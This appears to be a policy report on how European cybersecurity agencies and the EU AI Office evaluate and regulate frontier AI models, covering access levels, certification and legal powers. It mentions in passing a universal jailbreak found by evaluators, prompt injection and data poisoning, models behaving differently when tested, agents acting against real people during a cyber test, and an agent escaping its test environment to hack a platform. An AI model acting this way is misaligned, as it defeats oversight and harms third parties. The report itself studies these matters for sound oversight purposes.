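# European Cybersecurity Agencies as Hosts of AI Evaluation: ANSSI, the BSI and the Institutes Built on Them

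## What AI evaluation is and what cybersecurity agencies do

AI evaluation is the structured testing of an AI model or system to find out what it can do, how it fails and how well its safeguards hold. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their own models extensively and also bring in outside testers. Several governments have set up evaluation institutes. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the science ministry. France and Germany have placed much of the work in or near their national cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information) in France and the BSI (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik) in Germany.

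These agencies exist to protect computers and networks from attackers. How well that prepares them to test AI depends on the test, because officials use "AI security" to mean at least three different things. Suppose, for example, that a ministry gives its staff a chatbot that answers questions from internal documents. The chatbot runs on a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, which the ministry rents from an American developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls the trained network the model, and the application around it, with its interface, data connections and filters, the system. The ministry controls the system but shares the model with the developer's other customers.

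### Three kinds of test

The ministry will first worry about whether the chatbot resists attack, which is the security of AI systems in the strict sense. ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines this field much as it would for any other software, as the study of a system's vulnerabilities and of the remedies that preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker. A tester plays the attacker with a stated amount of access, such as the chat window alone or the ability to alter part of the training data. The tester checks whether a clerk can get the chatbot to reveal a personnel file the clerk has no right to read, whether an outsider can send in a document with hidden instructions that the chatbot then follows, and whether someone tampered with the training data before the model reached the ministry. ANSSI treats training as part of the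 supply chain, so poisoned data compromises the chatbot too. The tester may be the ministry's own security team, a hired auditor or a specialised laboratory. The result is a list of weaknesses, with what the attacker needed, what the attacker got and what would fix each one.

ANSSI does not treat ordinary wrong answers as a security matter. If a chatbot misstates the rules on parental leave, ANSSI classes the error as a problem of reliability, or "safety", and leaves it to others. It makes an exception for errors that could help attackers. One of its examples is an AI system that writes firewall rules from requests in ordinary language. If the system writes a rule that is too lax, an intruder can enter the network even though nobody attacked the AI.

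A cyber capability evaluation tests whether someone could use an AI model to break into other people's networks. It examines the model itself rather than the chatbot. Developers, private firms and government institutes all run such tests. UK AISI uses two formats. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, it must chain many steps across a simulated network.

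In April 2026 the institute used both to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

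Such a test produces a success rate under stated conditions, such as the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools available. When UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave success rates at turning a known vulnerability into a working attack, with 95% confidence intervals. Because the network in the April test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, UK AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended one. The institute has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run, against stronger controls and with no planted way in.

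UK AISI ran that test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The figures therefore describe what the models can do, and a customer of the public product might get much less out of them. Safeguard testing examines how much less, by having evaluators try to get past the refusals and filters. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in six hours UK AISI's researchers developed a "universal jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged.

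A high hacking score means that outsiders with access to the model behind the ministry's chatbot, or one like it, may be better equipped to attack the ministry's network. It does not mean that the chatbot is defective.

Evaluations also cover wider dangers, chiefly help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Testing for weapons help is also capability evaluation, but it needs different expertise, because someone has to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help a malicious person. Hurel and colleagues list "human uplift" evaluations, which assess what such a person could accomplish with the model, separately from tests of the model alone. To assess the risk of losing control, evaluators test propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging a task. Developers run these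 tests, as do UK AISI and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The result is usually a judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold of concern, and it is hard to reach that judgement with confidence. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes "evaluation awareness": models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in the two, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use. The ministry can hardly run such tests itself and has to rely on whoever did.

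ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* distinguishes the cybersecurity of AI, cybersecurity through AI (better defences) and cybersecurity in the face of AI (attackers who use it). BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* has nearly the same three headings. The chatbot's defences and AI-assisted hacking fit under these headings, but neither list includes biological weapons or loss of control.

### Levels of access

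What testers can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks access to the model by depth and treats information and time separately. The table largely follows this scheme. It puts the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, under white-box access, as Hurel and colleagues do.

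| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface only | The released product, with its filters and usage limits | Testing after release; the filters can hide what the model can do |
| Black-box, before release | Prompts and outputs, sometimes the model's written reasoning | A search for dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks before customers have the model |
| Black-box, safeguards removed | A "helpful-only" version without training to refuse, or the filters switched off | An estimate of the upper limit of capability, and of how much the safeguards hold back |
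| Grey-box | Probabilities behind each output, some internal activity, further training on the evaluator's own data | More precise measurements; drawing out hidden behaviour |
| White-box | Weights, architecture and all internal activity | A search inside the model for behaviour that questioning misses |
| Internal documents | Details of training data, the developer's own test results, the design of safeguards | A check on the developer's claims and blind spots |

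Outsiders seldom get the kinds of access listed further down this table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Sources also classify access differently. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only version as black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with source code and logs. When an agency announces that it has "access" to a model, readers learn little unless they also know which version it can use, with which filters and for how long.

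The time evaluators get with a model varies as much as the depth of their access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the deepest access Google gave any outside tester of Gemini 2.5 Pro was black-box with the safety filters off, and the longest continuous testing period was between three and five weeks. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find the obvious vulnerabilities but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

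Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. A helpful-only version of a model would be useful to a criminal, and output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture. An evaluator with deep enough access, or a thief who has broken into the evaluator's systems, might reconstruct the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work on site or through a controlled interface.

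Not every test needs the deepest access. A hacking range requires little more than a model that follows instructions with its safeguards off, while Apollo Research now argues for white-box access when testing for loss of control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, evaluators can test it without asking the developer for access. UK AISI tested two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their hacking ability similar to that of closed models from four to seven months earlier.

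### What a cybersecurity agency does

ANSSI, a fairly typical agency, has 658 staff and a purely defensive role, since France assigns cyber defence and cyberattack to separate parts of the state. Its most urgent work is incident response. Its emergency team, CERT-FR, receives reports, analyses the effects of an attack, looks for links with other attacks and works out how the victim can recover. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) records 3,586 security events that its teams handled that year and 1,366 incidents, cases in which the agency confirmed that an attacker had successfully acted on the victim's system.

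ANSSI also trains officials and gives advice, which included 28 technical guides in 2025. It vets products and services, and in the same year it issued 130 certifications and 369 "qualifications" (a separate French seal of approval). Another unit checks whether organisations comply with French and European rules on the security of essential services, electronic identity and certified products.

Of these tasks, certification is the most similar to AI evaluation. A certificate is a formal statement by an authority, based on a laboratory's tests, that a product meets a stated security standard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the current EU scheme, the EUCC, which is voluntary and based on the Common Criteria, an international standard.

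1. A sponsor applies and pays. TrustCB's *Terms and Definitions*, from a company that runs certification schemes, notes that the sponsor is typically the product's developer.
2. The sponsor submits a "security target", a document that defines the product, the threats it faces and the security requirements it claims to meet.
3. The sponsor chooses an assurance level, and the certification body checks that it suits the risk. The standard has five grades of vulnerability analysis. The level "substantial" covers the lower two and "high" the upper three.
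4. A licensed laboratory tests the product and writes a technical report. It must operate independently of the certification body. In France, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *CESTI approval procedure*, these laboratories are private companies with no ties to developers or sponsors.
5. The certification body reviews the report and, if it has no objection, issues the certificate.

Germany works in much the same way. BSI's *Certification* adds that the agency's staff accompany each evaluation and compare it with others so that all laboratories apply the same standard. The EU scheme does not let manufacturers assess their own products. France also offers a lighter certificate, and ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau* (2023) limits the laboratory's work on it to 60 person-days.

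This procedure differs from the testing of frontier models in two ways. First, a sponsor who wants the certificate must hand over everything the tests require, including source code where necessary, while an AI evaluator mostly works with what the developer offers. Second, the certified product is fixed. ANSSI's *Common Criteria Certification* (2022) explains that a certificate covers one specific version on the day of signature. Under the EU scheme it normally lasts no more than five years, and the sponsor promises to sell only products strictly identical to the one the laboratory tested. To certify a new version, the manufacturer has to apply again, although the BSI then examines only the changes that matter for security. AI models are harder to separate into changed and unchanged parts. In UK AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview, still under the same name, finished the 32-step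 attack in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3 and solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve.

### Why a government might choose such a host, and why it might not

A cybersecurity agency already has much of what it needs to run dangerous tests. Its staff are used to thinking like attackers, and many of them handle state secrets. It also knows how to license and monitor laboratories. *Sécurité des centres d'évaluation*, a procedure from ANSSI's predecessor, DCSSI, even includes rules for sending classified items. This may reassure developers who worry about their model weights being stolen. Secure facilities also protect the public from the tests themselves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. The institute then paused its riskiest tests and tightened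 its controls with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

However, cybersecurity agencies have a narrow focus. An agency that defines its field by the presence of an attacker has no obvious reason to employ biologists or researchers who study deception in models. Secrecy is another difficulty. The BSI publishes a product's certificate and report only if the applicant consents. An agency that works with classified material may also be slow to publish what it learns about a model, though outside researchers and other governments would want to check it.

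Regulatory powers could help or hinder an evaluator's access to unreleased models. Developers mostly give outsiders this access by choice, and they may be less forthcoming with a body that can also inspect or sanction companies. But a body with legal powers may be able to demand access. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU has given those powers to the European Commission's AI Office, not to national cybersecurity agencies.

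## The European AI Office: its powers and its capacity to test models

The AI Office, created in 2024, is a directorate of the European Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT. Under the EU's AI Act, only the Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, and it does so through the Office. If ANSSI or the BSI found that a model was helping criminals break into hospitals, neither could use the Act to fine the developer or take the model off the market. Both could still test the model, because the Commission's exclusive powers cover supervision and enforcement, not research.

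The rules for AI systems are different, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, changed them. It gives the Office sole charge of systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. The ministry built its chatbot on another company's model, so the Office supervises the model and a national market surveillance authority supervises the chatbot. If the ministry had bought a finished chatbot from the model's developer, the Office would supervise that developer for both. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the Office's new powers over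 systems to 2 August. The Omnibus did not change the Office's powers over models in Articles 91 to 93.

### What developers owe, and since when

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them (including by attacking them as an adversary would), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The risks cover a much wider range than any cybersecurity agency deals with. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they include cyberattacks, manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving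 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

Developers do most of the testing, and the Office checks whether they did it properly. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can show that they did. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not. Developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

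### From a first question to a fine

Most cases will probably begin with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation it must keep and anything else needed to check compliance. A developer that gives false answers or doesn't answer risks a fine.

The Office can also test the model itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives two grounds. The Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a formal warning from its scientific panel (a "qualified alert"). In both cases, it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. Before asking for access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.

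The European Commission can demand much deeper access to a model than outside testers usually get. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

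The Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the company does not learn what the evaluators tried. It can also set a minimum speed and volume for the developer's service, which should reduce the computing power the Commission has to supply. The regulation does not mention versions of a model without safeguards, but developers must not impose technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Safeguards that make a model refuse every request in a hacking test would arguably be such a constraint.

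The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, under EU procurement rules or directly from the scientific panel. The experts must keep what they see confidential and have adequate security. The developer can object to an expert it considers unqualified or dependent on a competitor, but the Commission decides.

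Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about it. It can also order the developer to comply with the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026) lists withdrawal from the EU market among the new powers. The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on a provisional finding that the developer has broken the law. It may therefore be able to stop a release before finishing, or even starting, an evaluation.

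Fines are the final step in enforcement. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages.

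The Omnibus lets officials of the Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff about the AI systems it supervises, but Articles 91 to 93 give them no such right for models. This gap may matter less than it seems, since the leading American developers do most of their work outside the EU, where the Office could not send inspectors anyway.

### What the Office has done so far

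On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready, and describes its approach before August as very cooperative. These requests appear to be the only formal step publicly known by early December. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92, finished or under way.

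The Office has followed frontier models without testing them. In May its director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Claude Mythos. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Sioli nevertheless referred to "our analysis of the model" and said the model had significant capabilities. Without access, that analysis presumably relied on what Anthropic and others had published or told the Office. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to a new model that month.

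### Staff, money and outside help

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the safety unit in the same month. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, put the unit at more than 40 in a reply to parliament quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

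Virkkunen's reply is also the Commission's main public defence of its capacity. After the news about Mythos, a Polish member of parliament had asked whether the EU had the technical means to enforce its rules. Virkkunen answered that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts 27 "technology specialists" from two rounds of recruitment and says the Office has attracted some top technical talent.

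However, not everyone in the unit can test models full-time. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for new staff, describes a technology specialist who might build benchmarks and run evaluations, but also investigate infringements, follow the market, deal with companies and help write procedures.

The call, which closed in September, was for about 40 jobs planned over 2027. These seem to be largely the same posts as the 38 extra enforcement jobs that, according to Soares, the Commission has proposed. Both depend on the 2027 budget. The call seeks specialists in offensive cyber capability, interpretability, the security of model weights, and chemical and biological risks, which suits the work well. The terms are less attractive. Recruits get a one-year contract, extendable to six years in total, and must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and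 pass the EU's recruitment tests. The citizenship rule excludes British and American evaluators unless they hold an EU passport. The preamble to the Omnibus calls for "a sufficient number of permanent personnel" with technical expertise, which is hard to reconcile with one-year contracts.

There is less information on the AI Office's funding and computing capacity. The Commission's August statement on enforcement described its advisers and complaint tools but gave no budget or computing capacity for model evaluations. For comparison, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) puts UK AISI's annual funding at £66 million and notes that it has priority access to computing and can pay higher salaries than the rest of the civil service.

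The Commission has tried to buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 it put technical assistance on AI safety out to tender in six lots, worth just over €9 million in total. Five lots covered risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The total is modest next to the British institute's yearly budget, and it is spread over many subjects. Separately, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, does some testing of its own, and a European testing platform is planned.

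The Office can also turn to its scientific panel, which the Commission appointed in June. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's 60 independent experts serve two-year terms and advise both the Office and national authorities. The panel had held its first meeting by early August. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing and evaluation. The Commission can appoint panel members to run evaluations, but the panel itself is an advisory body.

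Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. Some officials in the Office also considered it understaffed, and too low in the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis, according to an April Politico report cited by LaCasse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

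Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems right, because a unit of about 40 could probably evaluate a handful of models a year with outside help and the access it can demand, but could hardly test every important release for every risk on the Commission's list. The Commission's request for 38 more people suggests that it also considers the present number too small.

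Besides limited money and staff, the AI Office faces political pressure from the United States. After the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price". With this pressure in mind, SaferAI and other groups urged the Commission in an open letter to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve".

### Where the Office's remit ends

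The Office has no national security mandate, and more staff would not give it one. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Under its Article 2(3), the AI Act likewise does not affect the member states' competences in this field, whichever kind of body they entrust with the task. The Act also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. France and Germany can therefore give national security work to an intelligence service, a cybersecurity agency or a civilian institute without needing the Commission's approval.

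The Office can still test whether a model can hack, because cyber offence is one of the systemic risks in its remit, and a cyber range works the same way whoever runs it. Its tests differ from a national agency's in their purpose and in what follows from them. If an evaluation shows that a model can attack the control software of power stations, the Office can require the developer to add safeguards. It cannot decide how Germany should protect its power stations, and it has no right to ask German intelligence whether a hostile state is already using the model. Pralle and colleagues point out that the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market and by harm that spreads at scale, not by how exposed a single member state is.

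Fox and Leicht (2025) made this argument for a German institute in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, more than a year before the government decided to create one. They added that a purely advisory body could win developers' trust more easily than a regulator. The legal point is a strong case for national capacity, but it gives little reason to prefer one national body over another.

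Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule that the Act applies to companies placing general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act is harder to apply to what happens inside a laboratory before release, which further limits the AI Office. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times report, it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before release. The Italian politician Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

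The AI Office's right to access a model before release is much less certain than its right to test one that Europeans can already use. However, signatories of the code of practice have accepted some duties before release, and interim measures can keep a model off the market. The weeks before release are often the most valuable for security agencies, because the agencies can still warn the operators of vulnerable networks.

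### How a national finding could reach the Office

An agency that finds something alarming in a model can tell the Office. The Act does not forbid it, and a Commission official told Soares that the Office monitors concerns from national regulators. The Office would not have to act on such a report, but it could respond with a request for information. If the report pointed to a systemic risk, the Office could also go straight to an evaluation, because Article 92 gives the scientific panel's alert as the leading example of a trigger, not the only one.

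A market surveillance authority can make a more formal request. According to Pralle and colleagues, Germany's Federal Network Agency could ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where this is necessary and proportionate to the agency's supervisory tasks. A market surveillance authority can also ask the Office to obtain information from a model's developer if the developer is withholding it and the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system as a result. A cybersecurity agency that is not a market surveillance authority would have to pass its findings to the body that holds that role.

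The Omnibus sets out a fuller procedure for the AI systems the Office supervises. In its request, the national authority must name the company and give the facts and its reasons for suspicion. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act, by which time the developer may well have replaced the underlying model. The request must also go through the country's official contact point. Only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was by March, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

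The ministry with the chatbot may itself be able to complain to the Office about the model's developer, because anyone who builds a system on someone else's general-purpose model counts as a "downstream provider" and has the right to do so. If ANSSI tested the chatbot and traced a fault to the model, the ministry could attach the results to its complaint.

An agency could also take its evidence to the scientific panel. The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, require at least a simple majority vote for a qualified alert because of its possible consequences for the developer. National testers can try to persuade the experts but cannot issue an alert themselves.

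In principle, the Commission could appoint a national agency, or some of its staff, to evaluate a model. For AI systems, the Omnibus expressly allows the Office to borrow experts and investigators from national authorities, if those authorities agree. The rules for models refer only to independent experts, and neither provide for public agencies nor exclude them. ANSSI and the BSI would have little trouble meeting the secrecy requirements, but might find it harder to show independence. The Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with the developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. An agency that had signed an agreement for early access to a company's models might have to explain it.

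A national agency's finding is harder to use as evidence than as a tip. A developer facing a fine has the right to see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets and other confidential material blacked out. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see more. Confidential papers from national authorities are exempt, but the Commission may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. An agency with a classified test result would have to accept that risk or withhold the document. It can withhold it because Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states refuse to supply information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests. The agency's agreement with the developer may also forbid sharing, since companies fear that regulators will use what they have volunteered.

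The Office would usually do best to treat the national result as a lead and repeat the test under Article 92, with its own access and on the record. It would need enough evaluators to reproduce what a specialised agency had found. The shortage of staff would be the greatest problem for difficult hacking tests.

The Office will not be able to share its results freely with the agencies. The Act's confidentiality rules cover what developers hand over about their models, and the Office may use information it collects about AI systems only for the purposes of the Act. An agency that wants to know how well a new model can hack, so that it can warn hospitals or power companies, cannot count on the Office to tell it and will need its own arrangement with the developer.

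## ANSSI: applying product certification to AI

ANSSI is part of the French prime minister's services. The government created it in 2009 under the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), and it works for all ministries. Its director general, Vincent Strubel, told the National Assembly's defence committee in May 2026 that keeping France's offensive capabilities outside ANSSI helps preserve trust in the agency (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). The defensive and offensive sides meet in a coordination centre for cyber crises, which brings together ANSSI, the intelligence services, the military cyber command and the foreign ministry.

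The separation matters for testing how well an AI model can hack. ANSSI's staff know attacks from investigating them and from testing networks with the owner's permission. The people who build attacks for the French state work elsewhere and are probably better placed to judge whether a model can do something that skilled attackers can't.

### Staff, money and laboratories

Of ANSSI's 658 staff, 87% work on contracts and 10% are civil servants. Its 2025 budget, excluding salaries, was €44.2 million. ANSSI notes that €16.3 million of this came from a September amendment to fund the new national cybersecurity strategy. In *Direction de l'action du Gouvernement*, a Senate opinion on the 2026 budget, Cadic and Vallet (2025) put the agency's regular funds at €26.9 million for both 2025 and 2026. The whole SGDSN was to receive €318 million, including salaries.

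ANSSI can carry out about 50 security audits a year, while France has around 300 operators of vital importance and thousands of government and company systems that need checking. The agency's largest response to a single espionage case took 2,500 working days, or about 20 people for six months. LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, asked ANSSI to set up a dedicated team to respond to attacks faster and more strongly. Any team that evaluates AI has to compete with this work for staff.

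Sources disagree about how much ANSSI will grow. The 2026 budget provided for 668 full-time posts, 12 more than at the start of 2025. *Cybersécurité : l'État renforce la protection des Français* (info.gouv.fr, 2026) sets out a government plan, presented on 19 November 2026, that promises stronger protection for the state and essential services. Boero's *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos* (2026) reports that the plan includes a compulsory minimum cybersecurity budget for every ministry from 2027 and €200 million for AI. Two weeks after the plan was presented, La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported that new posts were being added slowly and that the government was struggling to strengthen its services. ANSSI could probably find a handful of AI evaluators among its present staff, but a team the size of the AI Office's safety unit, about 40 people,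 would require more than three times the 12 posts ANSSI gained.

ANSSI partly makes up for its size by licensing others to do the work. Since 2014 it has approved private firms to carry out security audits, and laboratories it licenses, known as CESTI, test products for certification. Post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) is a recent example of how ANSSI adds a new technology to this system. In March 2025 it updated its rules for approving cryptography. In September it licensed the first laboratory to test the new algorithms, and in October it issued the first two certificates. By then, most of the other laboratories were seeking the same licence.

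The process took about seven months, but it started from published algorithms, and a laboratory can check whether a product implements them correctly. AI has no equivalent yet. In its account of its work in 2025, ANSSI describes methods for evaluating and certifying AI systems as still under development, and mentions neither a laboratory licensed for AI nor an AI certificate.

### The risk analysis of February 2025

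ANSSI has worked on AI since 2017, at first mainly on using it to detect attacks. It widened this work in 2022 and now prioritizes the security of AI systems, which it defines as covering attacks and mostly leaving out ordinary errors. It identifies vulnerabilities at three levels, which for the ministry's chatbot are the model and other components, the way the application connects them, and the chatbot's place in the ministry's network. ANSSI wants testers to consider a model's weaknesses at all three levels. For example, a model that attackers can easily trick may be tolerable in a chatbot that reads only public documents but dangerous in one that can send emails.

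ANSSI applied this approach in *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), a risk analysis published for the Paris AI summit. Five French bodies contributed: the privacy regulator CNIL, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD. Nineteen foreign bodies from 18 countries co-signed the English version, including the BSI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and agencies from Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea. No American agency signed, although most of the leading AI developers are American.

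The analysis starts from the supply chain of an AI system, which it divides into computing power, models with their software libraries, and data. Different companies may provide each of these, and some protect themselves much better than others. It then groups attacks into three families:

- **Poisoning:** the attacker alters the training data or the model, so that the system gives wrong answers in general or only to a particular input.
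- **Extraction:** the attacker recovers confidential information from the finished system, such as training data or the model's parameters.
- **Evasion:** the attacker alters what the system receives in use, so that it no longer behaves as intended.

The paper describes five main risk scenarios. In the first, an attacker breaks into the servers that host the system. In the second, the attacker compromises a supplier, for example through an open-source library. In the third, the attacker uses the AI system to reach other systems, for instance through instructions hidden in a document. The fourth concerns people and organisations, such as staff who rely too much on automation or use public chatbots without permission. In the fifth, poisoned training data makes the deployed system give wrong answers.

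The analysis rates a break-in at the hosting servers as particularly plausible and serious. It describes poisoning as taking considerable effort, because developers already have practices that make it harder, but as potentially very dangerous in medicine or physical security. These are expert judgements. The analysis contains no probabilities, and nobody tested a model for it.

Its advice to organisations is mostly familiar from ordinary cybersecurity: map the suppliers, limit connections to other systems, monitor the system, and require human approval where an action could do serious harm. A ministry could use this advice to design a safer chatbot, but not to choose between two models.

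The advice to governments bears more directly on AI evaluation. The signatories want more capacity for security evaluation and certification, based on common standards. They also want cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes to agree on who is responsible for what. ANSSI and the BSI both signed before Germany had its own AI safety institute.

### The crisis exercise at the Paris summit

On 11 February 2025 ANSSI brought more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities to the Campus Cyber near Paris for a crisis exercise. The organisers thought AI and cybersecurity specialists did not cooperate enough, so they put both in each crisis room. An expert in crisis management and an expert in AI security led each room. They revealed the scenario in stages and asked the participants at each stage what they would do.

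ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) describes the two scenarios. In the first, opportunistic criminals exploited a critical flaw in an open-source model for office work, and data leaked through an AI assistant. In the second, a foreign state poisoned an airport's video surveillance data to compromise a critical AI control system. The participants discussed these attacks without attacking a real model, so the results are informed opinions. ANSSI notes that the recommendations do not bind the participants or the organisers.

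The most useful discussion was about repairs. When a company finds a flaw in ordinary software, it can usually send its customers a patch. ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* reports that participants thought this often would not work for AI models. It can be hard to find which word, phrase or other input triggers the flaw. Retraining is expensive, and a new version may interfere with customers' own fine-tuning.

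The participants suggested that, as a stopgap, a supplier could add stronger filters around the model, temporarily replace it with another, or adjust some of its weights. They also recommended recording a model's written reasoning so that investigators could try to work out why it had behaved strangely.

They found it hard to choose a safe model because there were no standard security criteria for comparing models and no agreed measures of how far anyone can explain a model's behaviour.

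### Why AI resists certification

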